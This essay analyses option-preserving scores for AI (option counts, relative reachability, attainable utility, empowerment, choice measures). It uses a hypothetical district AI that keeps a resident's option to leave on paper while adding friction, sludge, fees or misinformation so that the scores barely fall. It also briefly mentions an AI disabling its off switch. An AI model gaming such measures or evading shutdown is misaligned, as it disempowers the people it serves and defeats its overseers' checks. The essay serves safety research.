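# Nominal and effective options when an AI is scored on preserving choice

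## Options on paper and options in practice

An option is something a person could do or a state of the world she could bring about, such as moving to another town, refusing a treatment, or keeping a dog. In welfare economics, as Bervoets explains, all the options available to her at a given moment form her opportunity set. Economists and philosophers have long tried to work out when one opportunity set offers more freedom than another. AI safety researchers have taken up the problem because they want an option score, a number meant to measure how much choice a person has, so that designers can reward an AI system for keeping the number high or forbid it to let the number fall.

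Options exist in two senses, and a score can track either. A nominal option exists by rule or in the AI's model of the world, however hard it is to use. An effective option is one a person could take, given her means, knowledge and abilities. A right of appeal that costs more than a claimant has is only nominal for her, though it may be effective for a richer neighbour. In an ordinary bureaucracy, neglect makes some options unusable. An AI can do the same through search, because it is an optimizer, a system that looks for the actions that score highest on a given measure. If the measure counts only nominal options, and the AI's main task gets easier when people use fewer of them, then actions that keep an option formally available but make it unusable will rank near the top, even if nobody designed the system to be malicious.

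Suppose a protective AI runs a district's clinics, schools, transport and public records, and its operators have told it to keep residents from harm. The district lists five options for one resident: she can leave the district, change her doctor, decline monitoring, appeal a decision, or teach her children herself. In January, leaving takes two steps, such as giving notice of departure and requesting her medical file. By December it takes 200, including a health review, a second review because the first has expired, and an interview about housing at the destination, with a waiting period after each. An official could defend each step. If she has a 99 per cent chance of getting through any single step, her chance of leaving falls from about 98 per cent in January to about 13 per cent in December, even though all five options are still on the list.

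### Why anyone would score an AI on options

The more familiar plan is for a helpful AI to learn what people want. In an assistance game, for instance, the AI starts out uncertain about a person's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much she wants them) and infers it from her behaviour. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from the worry that AI decision-making could gradually disempower people. They doubt that goals are a reliable enough target, because people change them and behaviour may not be enough to identify them. The AI they design needs a behaviour model, which describes what a person would do in pursuit of each possible goal, and an understanding of which actions lead to which states. It forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. In the district, such an AI would need to find out what would happen if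 the resident wished to leave, but not whether she does. Heitzig and Potham describe it as a working hypothesis that this is enough to make an AI both safe and useful. They support it with proofs and stylised examples, and call for assessment with real people.

A more general argument is that health, knowledge, money and standing usually help a person get what she wants, whatever that turns out to be. People's final aims differ and change over a lifetime, but the means to them overlap a good deal. Advocates of empowerment (the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actions to determine what happens next) conclude that an AI could serve people well by increasing that capacity, with no detailed model of their values and so no risk of locking in a wrong guess about them. The argument is weaker in cases where people want less power for themselves, as they sometimes do so that a slip of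 the finger cannot do great damage or so that others have a say.

For an AI with the job of protecting people, the attraction of a score lies elsewhere: it holds the AI back. Nearly every option carries some risk. Cars crash on the road out of the district, a new doctor does not know the patient's history, and a system told only to prevent harm has a reason to close both. Heitzig and Potham mostly study an AI that pursues human power and nothing else, but they note that designers could instead use their measure as a constraint on another objective. The AI would then pursue safety, say, on condition that the measure never declines, or never falls below its starting value. (They warn that such a condition may prove impossible to meet.)

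A constraint of this sort is worth having only if the score is independent of what it constrains. In Carter and Costella's interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), the political philosopher Ian Carter remarks that liberals generally treat freedom as an independent standard of evaluation, not defined by utility or wellbeing. If the district's designers had counted an option only when the AI estimated that using it would leave the resident better off, the score would place no limit on an AI that estimated she was better off staying.

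The score also has to cover options she does not currently prefer. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit recalls Isaiah Berlin's objection to the idea that people lose freedom only when their preferred option is hindered. If that were true, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Similarly, an AI scored on whether people get what they prefer could raise its score by changing their preferences. If the score covers all five options, the AI gets no credit for persuading the resident that she never wanted to leave.

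### The count

The simplest option score is the number of options in the set. It looks too crude to need a theory, but Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that three axioms, each of which they call plausible, leave no other way to rank opportunity sets by the freedom of choice they offer. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates them. In plain words:

- Anonymity: any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom. Being able only to leave ranks level with being able only to teach one's children.
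- Strict monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or taking a shared option away from both, does not change how the two compare.

The only other assumption is that the ranking is reflexive (every set ranks equal to itself) and transitive (if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C). Together, these assumptions imply that A offers at least as much freedom as B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|, where |A| is the number of options in A.

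The district's options illustrate the proof. Anonymity makes {leave} tie with {change doctor}, and independence preserves the tie when "appeal" is added to both, so {leave, appeal} ties with {change doctor, appeal}. Anonymity also makes {appeal} tie with {teach}, and adding "change doctor" to both makes {change doctor, appeal} tie with {change doctor, teach}. So {leave, appeal} ties with {change doctor, teach}, though they share no options. Swapping one option at a time shows that any two sets of equal size tie, and monotonicity ranks a larger set above a smaller one. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the resulting principle "naive".

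The district's list has 5 options in both January and December, so the count doesn't reflect what changed in between, however we describe that change. If leaving is the same option however many steps it takes, the set has not changed, and any ranking of sets must rank the two months equally. If leaving in 200 steps is a different option from leaving in two, the set has changed, but anonymity gives the change no weight. The set {leave in 2 steps} ties with {leave in 200 steps}, and by independence they still tie when the other four options are added to each.

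Foster tested which axiom is responsible for the result by weakening the other two. He allowed an extra option to leave freedom unchanged instead of always increasing it, and he kept only the half of independence that concerns adding options. This leaves a family of capped counts, min(|A|, k), in which options beyond a ceiling k make no difference. He concludes that anonymity is the key axiom. None of the capped counts would register the 198 new steps either.

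Foster defends counting as an answer to the question of how to measure freedom when nothing distinguishes one option from another. An AI that avoids guessing at people's goals has more information than that, since anyone can count the steps between the resident and the district line without knowing whether she wants to cross it. Anonymity therefore discards information that the AI could use without knowing her goals. The main alternative Foster considers is to rank sets by their best option according to the person's own preferences. This ranking would reflect the extra steps only if leaving was the option she liked best, and it requires the knowledge of preferences that the score was meant to do without.

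The axioms also assume that people control their choices completely, so that the option they choose always comes about. Foster reports that Bossert criticized Pattanaik and Xu for this. The assumption is nearly true when there are two steps between deciding to leave and leaving. It is plainly false when there are 200, because a resident who chooses to leave but misses one deadline at step 140 is still in the district.

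The count can rise even when she has less effective choice. Pettit points out that a reward the person may refuse adds an option, doing the thing and taking the reward, while leaving the original option in place. If the AI offers a free taxi to anyone who changes doctor, the list grows to six. Heitzig and Potham see a similar fault in plain empowerment, since an AI maximising it would give people as many options as possible, including more than they can handle.

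### Formal and effective freedom

Political philosophers were arguing over the gap between nominal and effective options well before anyone thought of scoring an AI. In the standard exchange, the right praises the freedom that everyone enjoys in a liberal capitalist society. The left replies that this freedom is merely formal for the poor, because they cannot afford much of what the law permits. The right answers that this confuses freedom with resources, since a person is free to do whatever nobody will stop her from doing, even if she lacks the money to do it.

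Cohen (2001), in *Freedom and money*, rejects that answer. He argues that poor people are not free to do many things that others are free to do, and that poverty is among the most important restrictions on freedom. His reason, as *Freedom, money and justice as fairness* (2017) reconstructs it, is that money often removes legally enforced constraints. If the district charged for an exit permit, a guard at the gate would stop a resident who couldn't pay the fee and let her through if she could. Cohen presents his claim as a contradiction of Berlin, but the 2017 paper sets it against John Rawls, for whom citizens hold the same basic liberties while the worth of those liberties may vary with wealth. A designer of option scores need not settle whether Cohen or Rawls is right about the word "freedom". On Rawls's usage, the resident keeps her liberty to leave but it loses its worth, while on Cohen's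 she may lose some of the liberty itself. Either way, some number that the AI is answerable for has to include the loss, and the option count does not.

Philippe Van Parijs builds the distinction into his account of a free society. *Justifying Basic Income* (1996) gives his three conditions: a well-enforced structure of rights, each person's ownership of herself, and for each person the greatest possible opportunity to do whatever she might want to do. The last condition separates real freedom from formal freedom. It is close to the idea behind option scores, since it concerns what she might want rather than what she wants now. Amartya Sen's term for this kind of freedom is capability. Foster gives Sen's definition as the real freedoms people have to achieve "beings and doings" that they value and have reason to value, and presents the work on ranking opportunity sets as a theoretical basis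 for measuring capabilities. If so, an option has to be more than nominally available to belong to the set. Foster suggests one possible approach, letting an option belong to the set to a degree between 0 and 1.

### Removing, replacing and misrepresenting

Pettit's own republican theory of freedom is stricter than any of these. Under it, a choice is unfree if anyone else has the power to hinder it at will, even if they are benevolent and never use that power. By that standard, the resident was unfree in January, when leaving took two steps, because the AI could add the other 198 at will. An option score measures which options are open, but not who could close them.

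Pettit's account of hindrance, however, is useful to any theory of options. Someone can hinder a choice by removing an option, replacing it or misrepresenting it. The AI removes an option if it strikes leaving from the list, which lowers the count to 4. It replaces an option X if it adds a penalty or other burden that turns X into a worse option, which Pettit calls X-minus. The addition counts as replacement only if the person is not indifferent to it. If the resident must now fill in 200 forms to leave instead of two, and she minds, she no longer has the option she had in January. Misrepresentation leaves the option unchanged but misleads the person about whether it is available or what it is like, either by deceiving her or by manipulating how she perceives it. The AI might falsely tell her that departures are suspended, or describe the world outside so darkly that she never asks to leave.

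Thomas Hobbes held that only removing an option takes away freedom, and Pettit names Steiner, Carter and Kramer as recent defenders of that position. They reply to the case of the 200 steps that replacing an option also removes the possibility of taking it without the added burden. The resident can still leave, but she can no longer leave by Friday, or leave without sitting an interview. A list with separate entries for all of these would have grown shorter by December. But somebody has to decide how many ways of leaving to list, and there is no natural place to stop. Carter says in the interview with Costella that asking how much action a person has available led him into the philosophical problem of telling one act from another. The district's list has a single entry for leaving, so an optimizer scored on the count loses points for removing that option, but not for making it harder to take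 or misinforming residents about it.

Losing the capacity to take an option does not fit neatly under any of the three headings. Pettit treats the capacity to take each option as a precondition of freedom in a choice, so if someone lacks it, the question of whether she is free in that choice does not arise. He is thinking mainly of limits that no other person set. But an AI that runs a resident's clinic, her children's school and every form she fills in can also reduce her capacity, by wearing her out or by presenting the options in an order and wording she cannot cope with. She may know that she can leave and have the money to do it, yet still be unable to face the first form.

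## What the existing scores count

Researchers built most of the option scores in AI for problems other than the resident's. They designed relative reachability and attainable utility, from 2018 and 2019, to stop robots from doing needless damage on the way to a goal. Empowerment, from 2005, came from a search for a general drive that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its task. Only the three choice measures, from 2021, began as a way for one agent (anything that acts, whether a person or a program) to help another. All these scores use the terms "state", a complete description of the modelled world at one moment, and "policy", a rule that gives an action for every state.

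### Reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a robot to carry a box across a room without breaking vases, and they wanted this without having to list vases and everything else the robot might damage. Their penalty grows as the robot makes states of the world harder to reach. They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

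R(x; y) = max over all policies π of E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and γ is the discount factor, which is above 0 and at most 1. An AI can compute R from a set of states, a model of which actions lead from one to another, and a value for γ, without knowing what anybody wants.

If γ is 1, γᴺ is also 1 whenever the policy eventually reaches y, so the formula reduces to the highest probability, under any policy, of ever reaching y. The undiscounted reachability of leaving the district is therefore 1 both in January, when it takes two steps, and in December, when it takes 200. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value in Krakovna and colleagues' discounted tests, reachability falls from 0.98 (0.99²) in January to 0.13 (0.99²⁰⁰) in December.

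Those two figures equal the resident's chances of getting out when she has a 1 per cent risk of failing at each step, but they mean something different. The discounted score assumes that she completes all 200 steps and marks the option down for the wait. If the risk comes from her own missed deadlines, neither version of the score changes, because the policy that attains the maximum never misses one. (If instead the clinic loses one file in a hundred whatever she does, and she can't reapply, the undiscounted score does fall. Let her reapply as often as she likes and it returns to 1.)

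Reachability describes one state at a time, and a penalty has to cover the whole situation. Earlier work on safe exploration asked only whether the AI could still get back to some reference state. Krakovna and colleagues show what goes wrong with that: any irreversible act brings the maximum penalty, so a robot that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. They average the losses over all states instead:

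d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s in the model, and |S| is the number of states. The baseline is the situation chosen for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the AI had done nothing. At each step the AI receives its task reward minus β times d, where β is the weight of the penalty d.

Relative reachability is better than the option count in one respect. A state that becomes easier to reach adds zero to the sum, so it cannot cancel a loss elsewhere. Under the option count, a free taxi to a new doctor could make up for a closed road out of the district.

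The undiscounted version penalises only irreversible changes, so it does not penalise friction such as 198 extra forms. It was still among the best performers in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments when they paired it with a suitable baseline. They ran these experiments in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, with objects such as a vase about to fall off a conveyor belt, a dish of sushi on its way to a customer, and a box that could get stuck in a corner. None of the gridworlds tested whether the AI would slow somebody down.

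The discounted version registers only delay. Its designers acknowledge that it includes the time it takes to reach a state but omits what they call reward costs, such as a single step with a large negative reward. A departure fee of a year's wages, payable in one extra step, would lower the discounted reachability of leaving by 1 per cent. How much a delay lowers the score also depends heavily on γ. At 0.996, a value used in some of the tests described below, the 200 steps of December score 0.45 instead of 0.13.

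The exact formula also requires computing the reachability of every state from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not feasible in anything more complex than a gridworld. They suggest using a representative set of states. For a real district, somebody would have to choose that set, and if it contained no state in which the resident had left, the AI could close the road without changing the score.

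### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extend the idea from states to reward functions. A reward function gives a number to each state, or to each action in a state, and so can represent a great variety of goals. For each reward function Rᵢ in a chosen set, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, discounted over time, that the AI can expect if it takes action a in state s and behaves optimally for Rᵢ from then on. The penalty for an action adds up how far it moves these values from what they would be if the AI did nothing at that step:

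Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Turner and colleagues usually divide this by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, do nothing), multiply by a weight λ, and subtract the result from the task reward.

The reward functions can be random. The standard setup used 30, each giving every state an arbitrary value between 0 and 1, and Turner and colleagues found that as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour. They attribute this to abilities being correlated. Broken equipment, for example, gets in the way of many goals, including ones no designer thought to specify.

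In principle, attainable utility can count burdens that reachability omits. If a reward function gives a low value to months of form-filling, or to being a year's wages poorer, the most the resident can attain by leaving falls. Whether this happens depends on which reward functions are in the set. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a set with one function for each state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, reduces attainable utility to reachability, provided the AI cannot collect the reward twice.

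The absolute value in the formula means that gains count against the AI as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an AI that is about to be switched off can attain more by hiding or disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Applied to a person's options, the rule awkwardly penalizes an AI that cuts the 200 steps back to two. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the comparison with doing nothing but penalizes only changes for the worse.

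### Whose options the penalties measure

The policies in the maximum are the AI's own, so neither penalty, as published, measures the resident's options. Heitzig and Potham object that both measure what the AI's actions rule out from the AI's perspective, and so do not measure human capability.

*Be Considerate* (2021) raised this objection earlier, complaining that some then-recent work on side effects looked only at the AI's own future abilities. It proposed that an AI should learn to consider the welfare and continued agency of others. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) introduced a successor to the older approach, which rewards an AI for staying able to carry out a later task, with every possible goal state equally likely to be that task. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) repeats the criticism for both this method and attainable utility, saying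 that the futures they protect are "the agent's own options".

Turner and colleagues did this deliberately. They expect designers to give an AI the wrong reward function at first and correct it later, and they want the AI to still be able to pursue the right one after the correction. Two of their five gridworlds include a human, who isn't trying to get anywhere in either. One human paces back and forth near the AI's route, and the other is at the end of a pallet's path. The tests check that the AI does not bump into the first or block the second one's pallet.

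In the district, the difference is large. The AI runs transport and records, so it could approve the resident's departure and drive her across the line. It can reach the state in which she is outside as easily in December as in January. Even the discounted penalty for 198 new forms would therefore be close to zero, as it would be if the AI locked the gate and kept the key.

A designer can fix this by taking the maximum over the resident's policies instead of the AI's. The figures of 0.98 and 0.13 above and the rest of this section assume this fix.

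### Empowerment

Empowerment needs no such repair, because a designer can compute it for whichever agent she likes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, took the idea from the theory of communication. They treat an agent's actions as a signal that it sends into the world and its later observations as the signal that comes back. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel between the two:

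E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is a sequence of n actions, p(a) is the probability of each sequence, and S is the agent's sensor reading n steps later. The mutual information I(A; S) is the average number of bits of information about A that can be learned from S. An agent with a hundred actions has zero empowerment if it observes the same result whichever action it takes. If it can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable results, its empowerment is 1 bit.

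When actions always work as intended, the formula again counts options, here the distinguishable states the agent can reach in n steps, and takes the logarithm of that count. On an open grid, where an agent can stay put or move one square per step, it can reach 5 squares in one step (2.3 bits), 13 in two (3.7 bits) and 61 in five (5.9 bits).

In the district, the score depends a good deal on the deadline, n. Suppose that each of the resident's five options leads to a different outcome and that no other outcomes are possible. With n at 200 or more, her empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, in both January and December. With n at 100, leaving no longer counts in December, and her empowerment that month falls to log₂ 4, or 2 bits. So if the designers set n at 200, the AI can add 198 steps to the original two without lowering the score, but one more step would lower it as much as closing the road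 would.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that empowerment does not change when one reachable state replaces another, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss some side effects. If the AI closed the road out of the district and opened a swimming pool, the resident would still have five outcomes and 2.3 bits of empowerment.

Klyubin and colleagues describe empowerment as how much an agent "could do in principle", as distinct from what it actually does. They note that channel capacity requires complete control over the signal. Bossert criticised the same assumption in Pattanaik and Xu's axioms for counting. If the guards at the gate are unreliable, the channel is noisy and the resident's empowerment falls. If the resident herself is tired, hurried and apt to tick the wrong box, her score does not change, because the channel begins at her actions and the formula assumes she can choose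 those perfectly. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI that maximises channel capacity, which would have no reason to ask people to confirm an order because their mistakes do not affect its score.

The original measure is still in use. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), an "altruistic" agent picks whichever action gives another agent the most empowerment at the next state. The calculation sets all other agents' actions to zero, including those of the agent meant to benefit.

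### The best possible plan

Reachability, attainable utility and empowerment all take a maximum, either over policies or over distributions of actions. Each therefore gives the resident the score of someone who knows every rule in the district, never tires of the forms and always picks the right desk. Her actual chance of leaving may be any amount lower. She may forget, not have heard about an option, dread an interview or give up halfway. None of these lowers the maximum, so an AI can influence any of them without changing the scores.

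The AI can even raise the maximum while making things worse for the resident. Suppose it leaves the one competent departures desk as it is and opens a thousand others that lose applications. The resident now has more policies available, and the maximum over a larger set is never smaller than the maximum over part of it. All three scores stay the same or rise, while her chance of finding the right desk falls sharply.

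In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of reachability and attainable utility. They argue that these measures ignore the policies agents follow, so an assistant could steadily reduce a person's influence without changing the score, as long as it never fully removed her access to any state. This is right for undiscounted reachability but too strong for the discounted version, which falls from 0.98 to 0.13 when access merely becomes slower. Even the discounted score, however, does not change when something discourages people without delaying the best plan.

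Using the maximum still has advantages. An AI that looks for the best plan needs no theory of how people behave, and such theories can be wrong or chosen for convenience. Low use is also poor evidence that an option is closed, since very few people move house in any given month, even when moving is easy. And if the maximum is zero, even the best plan fails, so nobody can take the option. But the success of the best plan does not show that the resident would succeed too.

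### What a penalty would have to cost

How much this matters depends on what the AI gains from friction. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose the protective AI loses 10 points of task reward whenever a resident leaves, because it can no longer keep her from harm. If the AI increases the number of steps needed to leave from two to 200, the chance that she leaves this year falls from 0.30 to 0.02. This reduces the AI's expected loss by 10 × 0.28 = 2.8 points. To discourage such changes, its designers subtract a one-time penalty of β times her lost reachability.

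With undiscounted reachability, the loss is 1 − 1 = 0, so the penalty is zero for every β and the AI adds the steps.

With discounted reachability and γ at 0.99, the reachability of leaving falls from 0.980 to 0.134, a loss of 0.846. But relative reachability averages over all states. If leaving is one of 1,000 states in the model and the others are unaffected, the average loss is 0.000846, and the penalty exceeds 2.8 points only if β is greater than about 3,300. Krakovna and colleagues searched for the best β among values from 0.1 to 300, in gridworlds where completing the task was worth 50 points. At 300, the AI in the district would lose about 0.25 points for the friction and still have a net gain of roughly 2.5.

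The threshold of 3,300 depends on the assumption that only one state in 1,000 has the resident outside the district. If the model described her life elsewhere in more detail, with 100 such states that all became equally slow to reach, a β of about 33 would be enough. Her protection would then depend on how finely someone chose to model the world outside the district, regardless of how much leaving matters to her. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more valued states a greater weight in the sum, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That would help here, but the AI would need to know something about what people value.

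Setting β very high would also increase the penalty for every other loss. At β = 10,000, an AI that made one state in a hundred permanently unreachable would lose 100 points, ten times what it loses from a departure, so it would probably refuse to demolish a condemned building. Turner and colleagues ran into an extreme case of this with their own weight, λ. When λ was above 1, the AI never finished its task by reaching the goal, because finishing ended the episode and with it the chance to pursue any other reward function, and the penalty for that was larger than the reward.

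A capable optimizer would also look for something better than 200 arbitrary steps. Suppose it finds 20 especially off-putting steps that cut the chance of leaving to 0.05. It now saves 2.5 points instead of 2.8, but the discounted reachability of leaving falls only to 0.82, and β would have to exceed 15,000 to deter it. The penalty grows with delay, but the AI gains when people give up, so its search will favour steps that make the most people give up for the least delay.

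### Scores that use what people actually do

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) study a leader, which pursues its own goals, and a helper, which tries to give the leader more choice without knowing those goals. Their scores start from the probability that the leader will be in each state n steps from now, given the policy it actually follows, and do not use the maximum.

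- Discrete choice is the number of states that have a probability above zero.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p(s) log p(s), which is higher when there are more possible states and when they are more equally likely.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action. It equals entropic choice for a single step if every action leads to a different state.

If the resident will either have left or have stayed by the end of the year, her discrete choice is 2 both before and after friction cuts her chance of leaving from 0.30 to 0.02. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that discrete choice "discards information about the probability" of reaching a state. It may discard nearly everything that using the actual policy was supposed to add. They assume that the leader is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it picks better actions more often. In the standard form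 of that model, every action has at least a small probability, so every state the leader could reach within n steps does too, and discrete choice again becomes the plain count with a deadline.

Entropic choice does fall, from 0.88 bits to 0.14. The trouble is that it falls for other reasons as well. If the road is open, the resident has a job waiting on the other side and she is 98 per cent certain to go, her entropic choice is also 0.14 bits. It takes the same value if she grows fond of the district and nearly loses interest in leaving. Entropy measures how hard it is to predict where she will be, and people can be predictable because they are stuck or because they have made up their minds. (The metric that Heitzig and Potham propose, which has a precursor in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), avoids this by considering a wide range of possible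 goals.)

Chance can raise entropic choice too. Franzmeyer and colleagues exclude variety that comes from the helper's own actions, but not randomness elsewhere in the world. If a lottery machine at the gate lets through half of those who apply, a resident who is certain to apply has 1 bit of entropic choice, the highest value possible with two outcomes, although the machine determines where she ends up. Mutual information handles this case better. If we calculate it under the leader's own policy, without the maximum, it equals entropic choice minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the leader's actions. For the lottery, that is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

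Immediate choice is the easiest of the three to compute and the least suited to detecting friction. A form that the resident is as likely to abandon as to finish gives her 1 bit of immediate choice, the maximum for a decision between two actions. If she had to complete 200 such forms in a row, she would have the maximum at each form she reached, but her chance of finishing them all would be 1 in 2²⁰⁰.

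### What the experiments tested

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their scores in three simulated environments. The first was a grid in which the leader's goal was to get an apple. In one version, the apple was behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The researchers trained the leader first, then froze its policy and trained the helper to maximise the leader's choice. With a long enough horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper went to the switch and stayed there. With short horizons and little weight on the future, it did nothing useful and the leader never got the apple.

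In another version, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a corridor, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. It did so with a long horizon, but with a short horizon and a high weight on the future, it stood in the entrance and blocked the leader. A dead end offers few next moves, so keeping the leader out kept its measured choice high. This experiment bears most directly on the district, because a helper whose only aim was to give the leader choice shut it out of the one place it wanted to go. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that a longer horizon prevents the failure, but an AI with a bad horizon setting would presumably block people in the same way at the end of a narrow road.

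The other two environments used immediate choice only, to save computation. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a partner that acted at random, the leader averaged 19 per cent of the maximum immediate choice and collected 4 per cent of the available reward. With a cooperative partner, it averaged 55 per cent of the maximum choice and collected 94 per cent of the reward. A helper trained only on the leader's choice ended up about as useful as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers, and those trained on the leader's choice did better than those trained on its reward. The researchers suggest this was because choice gives feedback at every moment, while the reward arrives mainly when somebody catches the leader.

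These results support the claim that more choice often goes with more success, at least for simulated leaders in small worlds. They do not test friction imposed on a person. The door was either open or shut and the corridor either free or blocked, and no version let the leader through after 200 tedious moves. The leader's policy was also frozen, so it could not become discouraged. The helpers lacked the motive of the AI in the district, because they had no task of their own that would go better if the leader used fewer of its options.

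Later work has moved further towards policies that agents actually follow. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) calculates mutual information under an agent's own policy, known as effective empowerment, to judge how capable language-model agents are. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximise the same quantity for one simulated user and checked what happened to a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of randomly generated gridworlds. In a district with many residents, a score that covers only one therefore does not protect the neighbours. But these bystanders, like the leaders, followed fixed policies, so they could not become discouraged either.

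Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tested a method of this family on people. They note that channel capacity is hard to use in practice, partly because it requires a search over whole sequences of actions, and they replace it with a shortcut for programming. A language model estimates how predictable each stretch of code is, and the assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 participants, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative, and participants accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often. The assistant reduced the programmers' tedious work, but it had no other objective that wearing them out would have served.

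## Making an option costly

The AI in the district loses points whenever a resident leaves, so wearing people out would serve its objective. It can keep "leave" on the list and add friction, meaning the time, effort, money or distress involved in taking an option.

The AI can make an option harder to take in several ways. A delay can make an option useless if it leads to something with a deadline. If a job outside the district starts on 1 March and the exit permit arrives in April, the resident can still leave, but she has lost the job. Paperwork takes up her evenings and gives her many chances to make a mistake. A fee stops anyone who doesn't have the money and hardly affects anyone who does. Repeated confirmation also stops people. Ten screens asking whether she is sure take only a few minutes, but if one resident in twenty gives up at each screen, four in ten never get past the last. The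 AI can also attach a loss to leaving. The journey might be free and quick, but anyone who makes it could forfeit her housing allowance and her place in the queue for surgery, and get neither back if she returns.

None of this changes a count of options, and discounted reachability would register little of it beyond the lost time.

### Sludge

The economist Richard Thaler named bad friction "sludge" in an editorial, *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), calling it "nudging for evil". He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had used "nudge" for a change in choice architecture (how options are presented, including defaults, order and wording) that helps people make choices they themselves would judge better, without removing any option. In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein (2020) defines sludge as excessive or unjustified friction, and includes frustration, stigma and humiliation among its harms, along with lost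 time and money. Thaler and Sunstein later defined it as friction that makes it harder for people to obtain something that would make them better off "by their own lights" (quoted in Frolov, 2026, *Sludge, transaction benefits, and cognitive institutions*).

Each of these definitions requires a judgement about whether the friction is justified. To call the 198 new steps sludge, someone must first decide that they do too little good to justify them, and the protective AI would decide that they do plenty. *Sludge and transaction costs* (Shahab and Lades, 2021) keeps that judgement out of the definition. It starts from an older idea in economics, transaction costs, which are all the costs of a transaction apart from physically producing the goods, such as finding a seller, bargaining, and enforcing the agreement. It defines sludge as any aspect of choice architecture that leads people to experience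 these costs, and leaves whether the sludge is worth having to a cost–benefit analysis. An option score should likewise record that leaving takes 200 steps before anyone argues about whether the steps are wise. It therefore helps to use "friction" for whatever an option demands, justified or not, and to reserve "sludge" for friction that hinders people from getting what they want without benefiting them enough to justify it.

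Shahab and Lades distinguish the costs of finding relevant information, evaluating the options, carrying out a choice, and feeling bad along the way. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study the burdens governments place on citizens, use a slightly different list. In their terms, a resident faces learning costs when she tries to find out which office issues exit permits, compliance costs when she takes a day off work for the health review, and psychological costs when the interviewer asks her what she has against the district. Some of these costs would not appear in any schedule of steps and fees. In *Vulnerability to and acceptability of different types of sludge* (2025), a survey of 1,591 people in Ireland, respondents reported being particularly vulnerable to broken links, unfriendly staff, jargon and confusing websites.

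Fees are a point of dispute. Shahab and Lades leave out legal fees and administrative charges because these do not come from the way a choice is presented. Frolov includes them, arguing that a visa applicant faces the fee and the oppressive procedure together. Frolov's position is safer for an option score, because if the score covered forms but not fees, the AI could raise its score by replacing the 198 forms with a charge of a year's wages.

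### Does a cost take away freedom?

Shahab and Lades write that changes in choice architecture "never reduce freedom of choice". A page later they write that sludge can reduce freedom in the sense of being able to do what one wants. They are using the word in two senses, and philosophers disagree about which sense matters. (There may be more than two: Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, argues that a person can gain freedom without gaining freedom of choice, and the other way round.)

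Steiner and Carter reply to the 200 steps that the resident can still leave, but not without the added burden. The same reasoning applies to whatever else she might have done with her time. If leaving means spending her evenings on forms, the AI has made it impossible for her to leave and also spend those evenings teaching her children. Similarly, if a robber demands her money or her life, she can still refuse, but she can't refuse and stay alive.

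For Cohen and Sen, someone who lacks the means to take an option has lost the option itself. Sen stresses that people need different amounts of money to do the same thing. Someone who uses a wheelchair, for example, may need more money to get about than someone who walks. On their view, a resident who lacks the time, money or health for 200 steps is not free to leave, even if the rules allow her to.

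For a designer, the two positions are much closer if the score counts combinations of options instead of single options. Cohen himself compared a sum of money to a licence to carry out any one of many combinations of actions, which is close to how Steiner and Carter think about cost. A designer can treat free time the same way.

Suppose the resident has 10 free hours this month, and each of her five options takes one hour. She can do any combination of them, including none, so she has 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. If each option takes four hours, she has time for at most two, which leaves 16 combinations: 1 with no options, 5 with one and 10 with two. If each takes six hours, she has time for at most one, which leaves 6 combinations.

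| Hours per option | Options she can take singly | Most she can take together | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 32 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 32 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 26 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Until the last row, every option is still attainable, so a count of single options stays at 5. Steiner and Carter can read the final column as freedom lost because some combinations of options have become impossible, while Cohen and Sen can read it as the effect of having too little time. All four would want the AI held accountable for the fall from 32 to 6.

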